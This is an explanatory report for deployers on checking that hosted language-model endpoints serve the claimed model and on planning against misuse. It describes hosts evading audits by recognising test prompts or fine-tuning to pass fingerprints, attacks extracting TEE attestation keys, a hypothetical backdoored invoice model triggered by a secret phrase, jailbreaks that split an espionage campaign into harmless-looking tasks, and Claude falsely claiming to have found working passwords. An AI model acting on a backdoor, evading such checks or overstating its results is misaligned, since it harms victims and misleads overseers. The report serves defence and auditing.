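Small formatting differences can affect tests that compare text. In one of the researchers' comparisons on live services, the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint about 21% of the time. The rank test had flagged it 19% of the time with the space missing. The researchers did not test their method against a host that knows exactly how it works.

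### Log-probabilities

Log-probabilities contain much more information than the text, because they also show how likely the model was to choose other words. According to Cai and colleagues, comparing them is the strongest technique that relies only on software. But the same model gave slightly different values on different chips and software versions, so the deployer has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. A host can also stop returning log-probabilities.

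Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to handle the variation. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and repeat this ten times. For each token $i$ in the returned lists, they average the log-probability on two occasions, giving $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. The test then uses the average difference over the $n$ tokens,

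$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

and judges its size by shuffling, as the MMD test does. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for the MMD test.

The method can tell a deployer when an endpoint has changed. It compares the endpoint with its own past, so detecting a substitute that the host has used since the first day would require a trusted reference instead. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned the log-probabilities the method requires. A host can also easily recognise a repeated one-letter prompt, so the method is better at catching unannounced updates than deliberate evasion.

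### Tool choices

Some agent services return a tool call without any text, so the tests above have nothing to compare. AgentProv compares the choice of tool instead. Each of its 20 tasks offers several tools that do the same job, such as four ways to create a calendar entry. The tool descriptions are equally detailed and appear in random order. Training gives each model different tendencies, so one may pick "schedule_meeting" where another picks "add_event".

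The deployer runs each task 50 times on the reference and on the endpoint and records the share of runs in which the model chose each tool. The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of shares, and shuffling the results shows how large it could be by chance. The full audit takes 1,000 requests to the endpoint and usually costs less than a dollar. The reference can be an official endpoint, so the method also works on models with private weights.

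Wang and colleagues tested 36 open-weight models of up to 14 billion weights. AgentProv, the MMD test and the rank test each distinguished all 630 pairs. Their results differed when the researchers changed the system prompt while keeping the weights the same. Across five small models and three harmless system prompts, AgentProv wrongly flagged 1 of 15 cases, the rank test 8 and the MMD test 10. The MMD test flagged three of the five models even when the system prompt was a single space.

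Fifteen cases are too few to give a precise rate, and a longer prompt from an agent framework made AgentProv wrongly flag two of six models. It is still the best of these methods for a deployer whose reseller is likely to add its own instructions, but it is a poor choice for detecting compression, because it accepted both 8-bit models in the test and one of the two 4-bit models.

### Hosts that mix models or recognise an audit

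The results above mostly concern hosts that use a substitute for every request. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from two Llama models with 70 billion weights with answers from each model's 8-bit version. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the MMD test's power had fallen to about 0.05, which is how often it flags an honest endpoint. On smaller models, its power was usually that low even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. The 8-bit versions were almost identical to the originals, so the experiment does not show that a host could send 20% of requests to a much weaker model undetected.

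Benchmarks were no better at detecting compression. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. On a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher than the original. Cai and colleagues did not measure how well a host could evade benchmarks by recognising the questions, but doing so should be easy because the host only has to match incoming text against a public list.

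Exact comparison fails for the opposite reason. The team set services to always choose the most likely token, which in theory makes the output repeatable, but none of the 100 answers they compared exactly matched those of a local copy.

Mixing also weakens AgentProv. With GPT-4o-mini as the substitute for GPT-4o, the test flagged an endpoint that diverted 60% of requests but passed one that diverted 50%. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, it flagged an endpoint that diverted 70% but passed one that diverted 60%. Diverting half the requests to a much cheaper model would still cut a host's computing costs by nearly half, so Wang and colleagues are too optimistic when they argue that these thresholds limit what a cheating host can gain.

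Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a host that recognises their tasks and knows the genuine model's usual choice on each could reproduce those choices perfectly. They recommend keeping some tasks private and replacing them often. In one trial, they fine-tuned a small model to imitate a larger one on 48 tasks, and it passed on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones. The same advice applies to any test that uses special prompts, since Zhang and colleagues cite work in which a weaker model learned to pass fingerprint audits through fine-tuning.

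### API-TAIL step by step

*API-TAIL* focuses on hosts that divert a small share of requests. It is an October 2026 preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, a company that tested its own method. The deployer needs the claimed model's weights, so the method can audit an open-weight model such as Qwen or Gemma but not Claude or GPT. The endpoint only has to return text, with one answer per prompt.

The method distinguishes honest variation from diversion by whether all the answers shift together. They do when a host changes a setting such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the host instead diverts one request in ten to another model, most answers are unaffected, but a few are ones the claimed model would have been unlikely to write.

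**Scoring each answer.** The deployer runs the claimed model over the returned text and notes the probability it gives to each token. The surprisal of token $t$ at temperature $T$, written $s_t(T)$, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The model's probabilities also determine the average surprisal $H_t(T)$ to expect at that position and its variance $\sigma_t^2(T)$. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the standardised score is

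$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

Subtracting $H_t$ stops the score from penalising naturally unpredictable text, such as a list of names. As a simplified example, suppose the model gives one word a 90% chance and another a 10% chance at each of 30 positions. A genuine answer contains about three of the unlikely words. An answer with $k$ of them has $z = (k-3)/\sqrt{2.7}$, so five unlikely words give a score of 1.2 and eight give just over 3.

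**Aligning the temperature.** The deployer usually doesn't know the host's settings. It therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero:

$$\hat T = \arg\min_T \left|\sum_{r=1}^{N} z_r(T)\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers. This removes most of a shift that affects the whole batch. A few diverted answers move $\hat T$ only slightly and still stand out afterwards.

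**Counting the tail.** The deployer counts the answers that remain highly untypical of the claimed model:

$$K = \#\{r : z_r(\hat T) > 3\}.$$

**Setting the threshold.** Honest endpoints also produce some scores above 3. The deployer generates answers with its own copy of the model under each configuration $c$ in a pool $\mathcal{C}$ of legitimate ones. The company's pools had 16 to 19, covering different temperatures, cut-offs for unlikely tokens, penalties for repetition, a default system prompt and compressed weights. For each configuration, the deployer simulates many honest audits and finds the count that only 5% of them exceed. The threshold is the largest of these counts,

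$$\tau = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} q_{0.95}(K \mid c),$$

and the test flags the endpoint if $K > \tau$.

Alignment keeps this threshold low. When the temperature was instead fixed at 1, the threshold had to be high enough to cover every legitimate temperature, and the test's power fell to zero in three of the company's four settings.

### What API-TAIL detects

The company tested 26 endpoints that it considered honest, each serving either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and were generated at a fixed temperature. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and used each host's default settings. To imitate a dishonest host, the company mixed answers collected from a substitute model's endpoint with answers from the claimed model that it generated itself. The table gives the results for 200 requests, with 10% of them diverted to the substitute. The main substitute for Qwen3.8-27B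 was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, and the main substitute for Gemma-4-31B was the related Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

| Claimed model and answer length | Threshold $\tau$ | Power | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 | 0.33 | 0.035 |
| Qwen, long | 5 | 0.69 | 0.002 |
| Gemma, short | 8 | 0.89 | 0.003 |
| Gemma, long | 5 | 1.00 | 0.069 |

If an endpoint diverts 10% of requests to another model, 200 requests will return about 20 substituted answers, and the chance of getting none is less than one in a billion. The difficulty is recognising them. On long Qwen answers, the test flags the endpoint only if at least six answers score above 3, so if few genuine answers score that high, roughly a third of the substituted ones must.

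The test detects fewer substitutions when the substitute closely resembles the claimed model. Median power across all 16 combinations of substitute and setting was 0.99, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which comes from another model family, was easy to detect in every setting. Qwen3.6-27B was the hardest to detect. For its long answers from the developer's own platform, power never exceeded 0.07, even with 25% diversion and 400 requests. For short answers from the same platform, power was 0.42 with 10% diversion and 200 requests. The preprint does not explain this gap, but the platform's default settings may be responsible, since the company fixed the settings only for short answers.

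Passing the test is therefore good evidence against crude substitution but weak evidence against a host selling last year's version as this year's. The previous release may also be the substitute that harms the deployer least.

The false-alarm rates depend on the pool of configurations. When the company removed the repetition penalties from the pool, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers. The company also set aside hosts that compress weights to 4 bits, ignore the requested temperature or document a system prompt of their own. The test flagged one host with a documented system prompt in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. A deployer that knows about such a prompt should add it to the pool.

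Nobody outside the hosts knows for certain that all 26 endpoints served the claimed model, because the company relied on the hosts' documentation and a short check of their settings. The company reports that the MMD and rank tests had no power in its main comparison on short answers once it had recalibrated them to allow for the same pool. It adapted both tests itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, the result suggests that tests that look strong against one fixed reference can lose most of their power when they have to tolerate ordinary differences between hosts.

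A deployer without the weights cannot use log-probabilities from the endpoint instead. When the company calculated scores from only the 20 most likely tokens, the test's power on long Qwen answers dropped from 0.69 to 0.08, because the informative tokens usually rank below the top 20.

### Repeating an audit

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, so a deployer can afford to repeat it. With power 0.69, one audit misses a dishonest host 31% of the time, and three independent audits all miss it with probability $0.31^3 \approx 0.03$.

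Combining the requests into one audit works slightly better than splitting them between two. On long Qwen answers, one audit of 400 requests had a power of 0.93, while two independent audits of 200 would catch the host at least once with probability $1 - 0.31^2 \approx 0.90$. With a single audit, there is also only one chance of a false alarm.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If an honest endpoint has false-alarm rate $a$, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weekly audits is

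$$1 - (1-a)^{52}.$$

The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 10% for $a = 0.002$ and about 98% for $a = 0.069$, with three or four false alarms in a typical year at the higher rate. That rate comes from one Gemma host, and none of the other eight exceeded 0.007. A deployer doesn't know in advance which kind of host it has. At the usual 5% rate, the chance is only slightly lower, at 93%.

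After a single alarm, the deployer should therefore run a second audit before accusing the host. If the deployer acts only when both audits flag the endpoint, the chance of a false accusation within a year falls from 98% to about 22% for the worst Gemma host. This barely reduces the chance of catching the main Gemma substitute, because each audit catches it nearly every time. On long Qwen answers, the chance of catching the host in a given week would fall from 69% to 48%, but false alarms are already so rare that the deployer hardly needs confirmation.

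The probability that an alarm has caught a dishonest host also depends on the share of hosts that are dishonest. Suppose one host in twenty diverts 10% of its requests to the main substitute. With the figures for long Qwen answers, a host that triggers an alarm would have about a 95% chance of being dishonest. With the power for long Gemma answers and the worst host's false-alarm rate, the chance would be 43%.

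All these calculations assume that the audits are independent, but several ordinary situations break that assumption. A false alarm caused by a permanent setting, such as the documented system prompt, will return every week, so a second alarm adds almost no evidence. Misses can repeat too. If the substitute is the previous Qwen release with the developer's settings, ten audits will probably all miss it. Reusing the same 200 prompts also makes the results more alike than the formula assumes.

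An audit can also miss a substitute model because of when it runs or which account it uses. A host that diverts traffic only during busy hours will pass every audit run in quiet hours. Some services keep sending a customer to the same server, as happened with Anthropic's routing bug. If a host permanently assigned one account in ten to the substitute, it would divert about 10% of its traffic, but an audit from a single account would receive either all its answers from the substitute or none. A deployer that audited from a separate test account would have a 90% chance of never reaching the substitute, however many audits it ran, even if the substitute answered every request from its production account.

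The audit should therefore use the production account, fresh prompts and requests spread over the week. A deployer that holds the weights could also apply API-TAIL to answers that its product has already received, provided it calibrates the threshold on similar prompts with the same instructions. The host would then have no separate audit to recognise.

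## Proof that a host can supply

A deployer that tests an endpoint from outside can judge only the answers it receives. A cooperative host can also provide evidence about how it computed each answer, either as a signed report from its hardware or as a mathematical proof.

### Attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's operator cannot normally read or change its contents. Attestation is a signed report from the hardware about which software is running in the TEE. Cai and colleagues explain that a language model needs two TEEs. The main program runs in a protected virtual machine on the CPU, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's recent GPUs provide the other TEE. An encrypted channel connects the two.

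As the virtual machine starts, the hardware records a hash, called a measurement, of the operating system's kernel, the files the kernel starts from and its start-up options. A program among those files then checks the contents of the disk, and the inference program on that disk checks the hash of the model's weights. To load different weights, the host would have to change one of these programs, and that change would either fail an earlier check or alter the measurement.

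The inference program also generates a pair of keys, one private and one public. The processor then signs a report

$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(M, H(pk)\big),$$

where $M$ is the measurement, $H(pk)$ is a hash of the program's public key, and $k$ is an attestation key that the chip maker vouches for and that should never leave the hardware.

The deployer checks the signature and compares $M$ with the value it expects. It needs the source code of the inference software to work out that value, but the weights can stay private. Anyone can compute the correct hash for an open-weight model. For a private model, the deployer can check only that a given name always has the same hash.

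Finally, the deployer's software opens an encrypted connection and checks that the other end holds the private key that matches $pk$. Without this step, a host could show a genuine report from one machine and answer requests on another. If an intermediary decrypts the traffic, the deployer's connection ends at the intermediary and not inside the TEE, so the report does not apply to that connection.

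A valid report identifies the program but doesn't show that the program does what the host claims. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, notes that the hardware protects the environment and not the program inside it. If the measured program forwards every request to a cheaper model, the report will still be valid, so somebody has to read the code to detect this. The measurement covers a hidden system prompt only if the prompt is part of the measured code or disk.

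### The cost of trusted hardware, and the case for it

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama-3-8B on a single H100 GPU. With one request at a time, the TEE cut output from 117 to 99 tokens a second, a loss of 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, while the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. They argue that total output under load matters most to hosts, which serve many customers at once and charge by the token. The test doesn't measure the slowdown for a model large enough to need several GPUs.

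They argue for TEEs on the grounds that a host can defeat output-based tests by compressing the weights, mixing two models or recognising audit questions. Inside a TEE, the host would have to load different weights or change the software to do any of this, and attestation would reveal either change. The main obstacle is that hosts have to adopt the technology and publish their inference software. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation ties the deployer to particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Suppliers may still have their own reasons to adopt TEEs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the approach as a way to protect the company's weights and its users' data.

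### Attackers with the machine in hand

Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025, describes an attack in which someone fits a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that this works because current TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An attacker who watches for repeats can work out secrets without breaking the encryption.

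The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. Anyone who has $k$ can sign any measurement. *TEE.fail* demonstrated this with a report full of nonsensical measurements that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The stolen keys also let the researchers defeat NVIDIA's protection and run AI workloads outside any TEE.

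Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, also uses an interposer. It makes several memory addresses point to the same physical location and exploits the overlap to extract secrets. AMD's firmware now checks for such overlaps at startup and records in the attestation report that it did so. AMD added this check in response to BadRAM, an earlier attack of the same type. The check does not address *TEE.fail*, which only has to observe the traffic.

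Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope. That is reasonable if the attacker is a remote intruder, who cannot attach a device to the host's memory. In that case, attestation should still reveal a swapped model unless the chip's firmware has flaws.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that *TEE.fail* also requires control of the operating system's kernel, but a dishonest host already has that. The attack then depends on whether the host can physically access the hardware. *TEE Anchor* observes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. This protects a deployer whose host rents servers from a large cloud company, unless the deployer suspects the cloud company itself.

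A host that rents its servers could still buy one machine, extract its attestation key, and use that key to sign reports for an unprotected server. The signature alone does not show where the attested machine is or who can open it, so the deployer needs separate evidence of both.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that binds it to those weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produce that answer from the prompt. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof, even years later.

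Checking is cheaper than recomputing because it relies on random tests. Suppose a host claims that two matrices $A$ and $B$ multiply to give $C$. A checker can choose a random vector $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr,$$

which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If even one number in $C$ is wrong, the test will almost certainly fail, provided the entries of $r$ come from a large enough range. Proof systems apply related tests to every step of the model and use the commitment to spare the checker from holding $A$ and $B$.

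Two systems from November 2026 show how much overhead such proofs currently add. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a research prototype. Its performance figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes the other system.

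| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion weights |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 |
| GPU time | 72 to 94 times ordinary serving | 41 to 50 times running the same integer model |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
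| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads | 19 seconds on one CPU core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, or about $16 per million tokens, on top of the cost of the answers. This is a large improvement on earlier systems. According to *DiFR* (2025), zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through Llama-2-13B. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick.

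By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling or detect when the host has cut a reply short. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and how the model sampled each token. These comparisons are from Solberg, who has a rival system to promote. About 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a private model's weights, so Sable suits only open-weight models.

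Both systems prove an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results vary slightly with the hardware and how the host groups requests. The integer version is in effect a slightly different model. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg found that its most likely token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from conventional inference matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. A host that wants to prove its answers exactly therefore has to serve the integer version, so the deployer should test that version for quality.

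Song proposes to prove ordinary floating-point inference by checking a random sample of the computation and allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation, or substitute just under half the tokens, in every response and still pass. The check would catch a provider that sent a whole request to another model, which is the more common kind of cheating. Lowering both limits from 50% to 10% requires 6.6 times as many samples. Song gives a complete proving time only for a model with 0.6 billion weights, which took 450 seconds, so the proving time for a commercial model is unknown.

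A deployer cannot yet count on buying such proofs. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, and its published code is an unmaintained research artifact. According to Ticong, Anthropic has announced no plan to build FlashProve into its commercial services.

### Cheaper commitments

If the deployer or an auditor holds the weights, the host can provide much smaller evidence. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the host records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations while it generates an answer. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the two fingerprints, with some tolerance for rounding. Checking is quicker than generating because the verifier can process the whole text at once instead of word by word. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 33 kilobytes for a 4,096-token answer. In *TOPLOC*'s own tests, the method detected every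 change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used such proofs to check work from outside computers its developers did not trust. The verifier checked answers up to 100 times faster than those computers produced them. It can also check a random sample of batches and penalise any cheating it finds. If it checks 5% of batches, a host that cheats on 100 of them has a $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, chance of going undetected.

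Activations show that the genuine model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A host could write an answer with a cheap model and then run the genuine one over it to get the right fingerprint. Song calls this laundering. The validators in *INTELLECT-2* also examine how the model sampled its tokens, which makes this trick harder. Customers of a closed model cannot check the fingerprint, because they don't have the weights and can't see any hidden instructions that the host added.

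*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way for a host to supply evidence of its computation without giving the client the full model. The host commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, then reveals the values and weights along selected paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The evidence is larger, at about 3.4 MB against 183 kB, and covers only the selected paths, so a host that falsifies a small part of the computation is more likely to escape detection.

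### Contracts, version commitments and audits

Most deployers will have to rely on the host's promises for now. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey by one individual, states that API contracts typically do not commit the host to running the weights of the model it bills for. This is weak evidence about contracts in general, but a deployer can check its own contract.

A version commitment is a promise that a model name will always refer to the same weights. Cai and colleagues urge providers to disclose exact versions, including any compression. If the host also publishes a hash of the weights, the deployer can use attestation to check whether the host is keeping the promise. An audit right lets the deployer or its representative examine the host's records and machines. The auditor sees only what the host shows during the audit, but can investigate things that no proof of inference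 covers, such as who keeps copies of the prompts.

| Assurance | If an intruder swaps the model remotely | If the host swaps it to save money |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Reveals the swap | Reveals it unless the host has extracted an attestation key |
| Cryptographic proof | Reveals it in every answer with a full proof | Same |
| *TOPLOC* fingerprint | Reveals it in the answers that the verifier checks | Same, apart from laundering |
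| Version commitment | Does not reveal it | Makes it a breach of contract |
| Audit right | May reveal it in the host's logs | May reveal it if the logs are honest |
| Right to compensation | May make the host pay for the damage | Deters a host that the deployer can find and sue |

A contract would have given customers of the shadow APIs little protection, since most of those sellers had no verifiable identity. With an established company, a contract can require attestation for every connection. It can also let an auditor check who has physical access to the servers, since attestation is weakest against people with that access.

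### A genuine model that is unsafe

Suppose the bank now rents its invoice model from the dishonest supplier instead of downloading it. The supplier runs the model in a TEE in a well-guarded data centre and attaches a full cryptographic proof to every answer. A thief submits an invoice with the secret phrase in the footer, and the model recommends payment. The attestation report is valid because the agreed software and weights are running, and the proof is valid because the committed weights do produce that recommendation. Neither reveals the backdoor, because it is part of the model that the supplier promised to serve.

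Proof of identity is useful for safety when someone has already examined the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to know whether the running model is the one that outside evaluators tested or a modified version that their results no longer apply to. If evaluators had tested the invoice model and recorded its hash, the bank could confirm that it was using the same weights. The bank would still be exposed if none of the evaluators' test invoices contained the phrase.

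## Planning for misuse by users and account thieves

A model can help a user harm somebody even if its supplier and host are honest and it answers every request competently. One way this happens is misuse enablement, which Vassilev and colleagues define as an attacker deliberately circumventing the owner's technical restrictions on the use of a generative system.

Misuse needs its own category because the other goals don't describe it well. When someone gets round a model's refusals and obtains working malware, the output may be fast and accurate, whereas tricking a model into approving a false invoice makes it produce a wrong result. The service also keeps running for everyone else, and no secret leaks. The harm falls on the people whose computers the user attacks, so a deployer that monitors only accuracy and uptime will not notice.

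The definition also depends on what the owner has restricted. A fraudster who asks for a phishing email has not circumvented any restriction if nobody forbade phishing emails. A deployer should therefore write down what its product must not do before planning how to stop people from evading those limits. With a rented model, the supplier, the host and the deployer may each set their own restrictions. For example, a student who gets a shop's chatbot to write his essay has evaded only the shop's restrictions, and the shop pays for the tokens.

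### Four kinds of access

| What the attacker has | What the attacker does | Who suffers | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's account | Gets round refusals and filters with prompts | People outside the system, and sometimes the deployer | Supplier, host and deployer |
| A copy of open weights | Retrains the copy so that it no longer refuses | People outside the system | Supplier, but only before release |
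| A stolen password or API key | Uses the service as somebody else | The account's owner, who also gets the bill | Account owner and host |
| One or more customer accounts | Trains a rival model on the answers | Whoever owns the model | Supplier and host, or the deployer if the model is its own |

Only the first two rows are misuse enablement by NIST's definition. Key theft is an ordinary computer security problem, and NIST treats copying a model as a privacy attack. The same person can do several of these things, such as stealing a key and then using it to bypass restrictions.

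### Getting round restrictions with prompts

Vassilev and colleagues sort hand-written jailbreaks into two groups. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put the request in a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training hardly covered. Attackers can also automate the work by having one model write prompts and another judge the answers until a prompt succeeds.

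The supplier can respond by retraining the model, and the host can add filters. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing about stolen access to its Azure OpenAI service, describes classifiers that check both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each on four levels of severity. By default, the service holds text back until the filter has checked it. A customer can choose to receive the text immediately and the filter's result later, in which case a user may read a prohibited answer before the filter flags it. Vassilev and colleagues add that a model used as a filter can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

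A filter that judges each message separately can also miss a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were carrying out defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It counted about 30 targets and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

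Anthropic also estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, so the figure measures only who carried out the steps. People chose the targets, approved the move from scanning a network to breaking in, and decided what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it claimed to have found passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

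This account comes from Anthropic itself, which could see only the part of the operation that went through Claude. The account names no victims and gives no network addresses or file hashes that outsiders could check. It is good evidence that determined users can get past the restrictions on a hosted model, since a company has little reason to invent such a failure. Outsiders will find it harder to assess the 80 to 90% figure and the attribution to a state.

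The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. A deployer can look for the same kind of pattern if it keeps logs by user and reads them. It is often better placed to do this than the host because it knows which user sent each request and what the product is for, while the host may receive all the users' requests through a single account. For example, a law firm's AI research assistant does not need to scan networks, so the firm can withhold the tools for doing so, however convincing a user's story is.

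Identity checks make bans more effective because they make it harder for a banned user to open a new account. Vassilev and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of queries, the settings users can change and the detail the service returns. These limits inconvenience honest users too, so a deployer might apply them first to new accounts.

Contracts may require deployers to help prevent misuse. Microsoft's customer agreement, as the complaint quotes it, makes the customer responsible for any use by its end users that breaks the agreement. A separate code of conduct requires customers to test their applications, limit inputs and outputs, look for fraudulent accounts and provide meaningful human oversight. A company that leaves misuse prevention entirely to the host could therefore breach its contract because of what one of its users did.

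### Stolen keys and passwords

Microsoft's complaint concerns a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members collected exposed customer credentials from public sources, used them to access AI services, and resold the access with instructions for producing forbidden content. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted and sold them, and the buyers used them to make images. According to the complaint, the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

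A threat model needs separate entries for stolen access and for misuse enablement. Microsoft claims that three of the alleged users entered its systems unlawfully, but it does not appear to have found that they made anything against its content rules. Refusals and content filters would therefore have had nothing to block.

These are Microsoft's allegations. It first sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and named four defendants in February 2025. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later summary of its cases, reports that the action cut off the group's revenue but mentions no final judgment. Microsoft also presents the quarrels that broke out among members as evidence of deterrence. The quarrels suggest that the lawsuit disrupted this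 group, but they are little evidence of whether it discouraged others.

For a deployer, a stolen API key is more serious than a stolen user password. A thief with a user's password still has to go through the deployer's product, with its system prompt, output checks and logs, but a thief with the API key can bypass all of these by sending requests straight to the host. The deployer therefore has to set its limits at the host, as far as the host allows. Useful limits include a spending cap, a list of network addresses from which the key works, and a separate key with minimal permissions for each application.

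Keeping keys out of public code would remove the source of stolen keys that Microsoft describes. The deployer can also compare the host's usage records with its own logs every day. If any requests appear only in the host's records, they came from somewhere else, and the deployer should cancel the key before looking for the leak.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when customers distil someone else's model without permission. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* notes that these customers need only a large number of the model's answers, not its source code or weights.

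NIST classes model extraction as a privacy attack because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, machine-learning researchers have tended to say "privacy" where computer security specialists would say "confidentiality". The label can lead a deployer to choose the wrong defence, such as differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what a model reveals about any one training record. It protects the training data but gives no guarantee against extraction.

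Distillation also fits NIST's definition imperfectly. A distiller may want only similar performance at a task such as coding, not the weights or a full equivalent of the model, and the supplier willingly sent every answer the distiller uses. The case for calling distillation a privacy attack is stronger when the distiller extracts reasoning steps that the supplier tries to hide.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign, which Ofonagoro puts at 28 million responses (*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*,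 2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

A limit on each account does little by itself. The February figures average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. If a copier needs 100,000 answers and the limit is 100 a day, a single account would take almost three years, but 1,000 accounts would take one day. Rate limits therefore have to be combined with identity checks that make extra accounts hard to obtain, or with monitoring that detects when many accounts are doing the same work. Anthropic describes prompts that looked ordinary individually but arrived tens of thousands of times, with slight variations, from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

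Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and says that the companies copying it bought access through resellers. One such network allegedly ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. A deployer that buys cheap access from a reseller could be one of those customers and lose service when the supplier bans the accounts.

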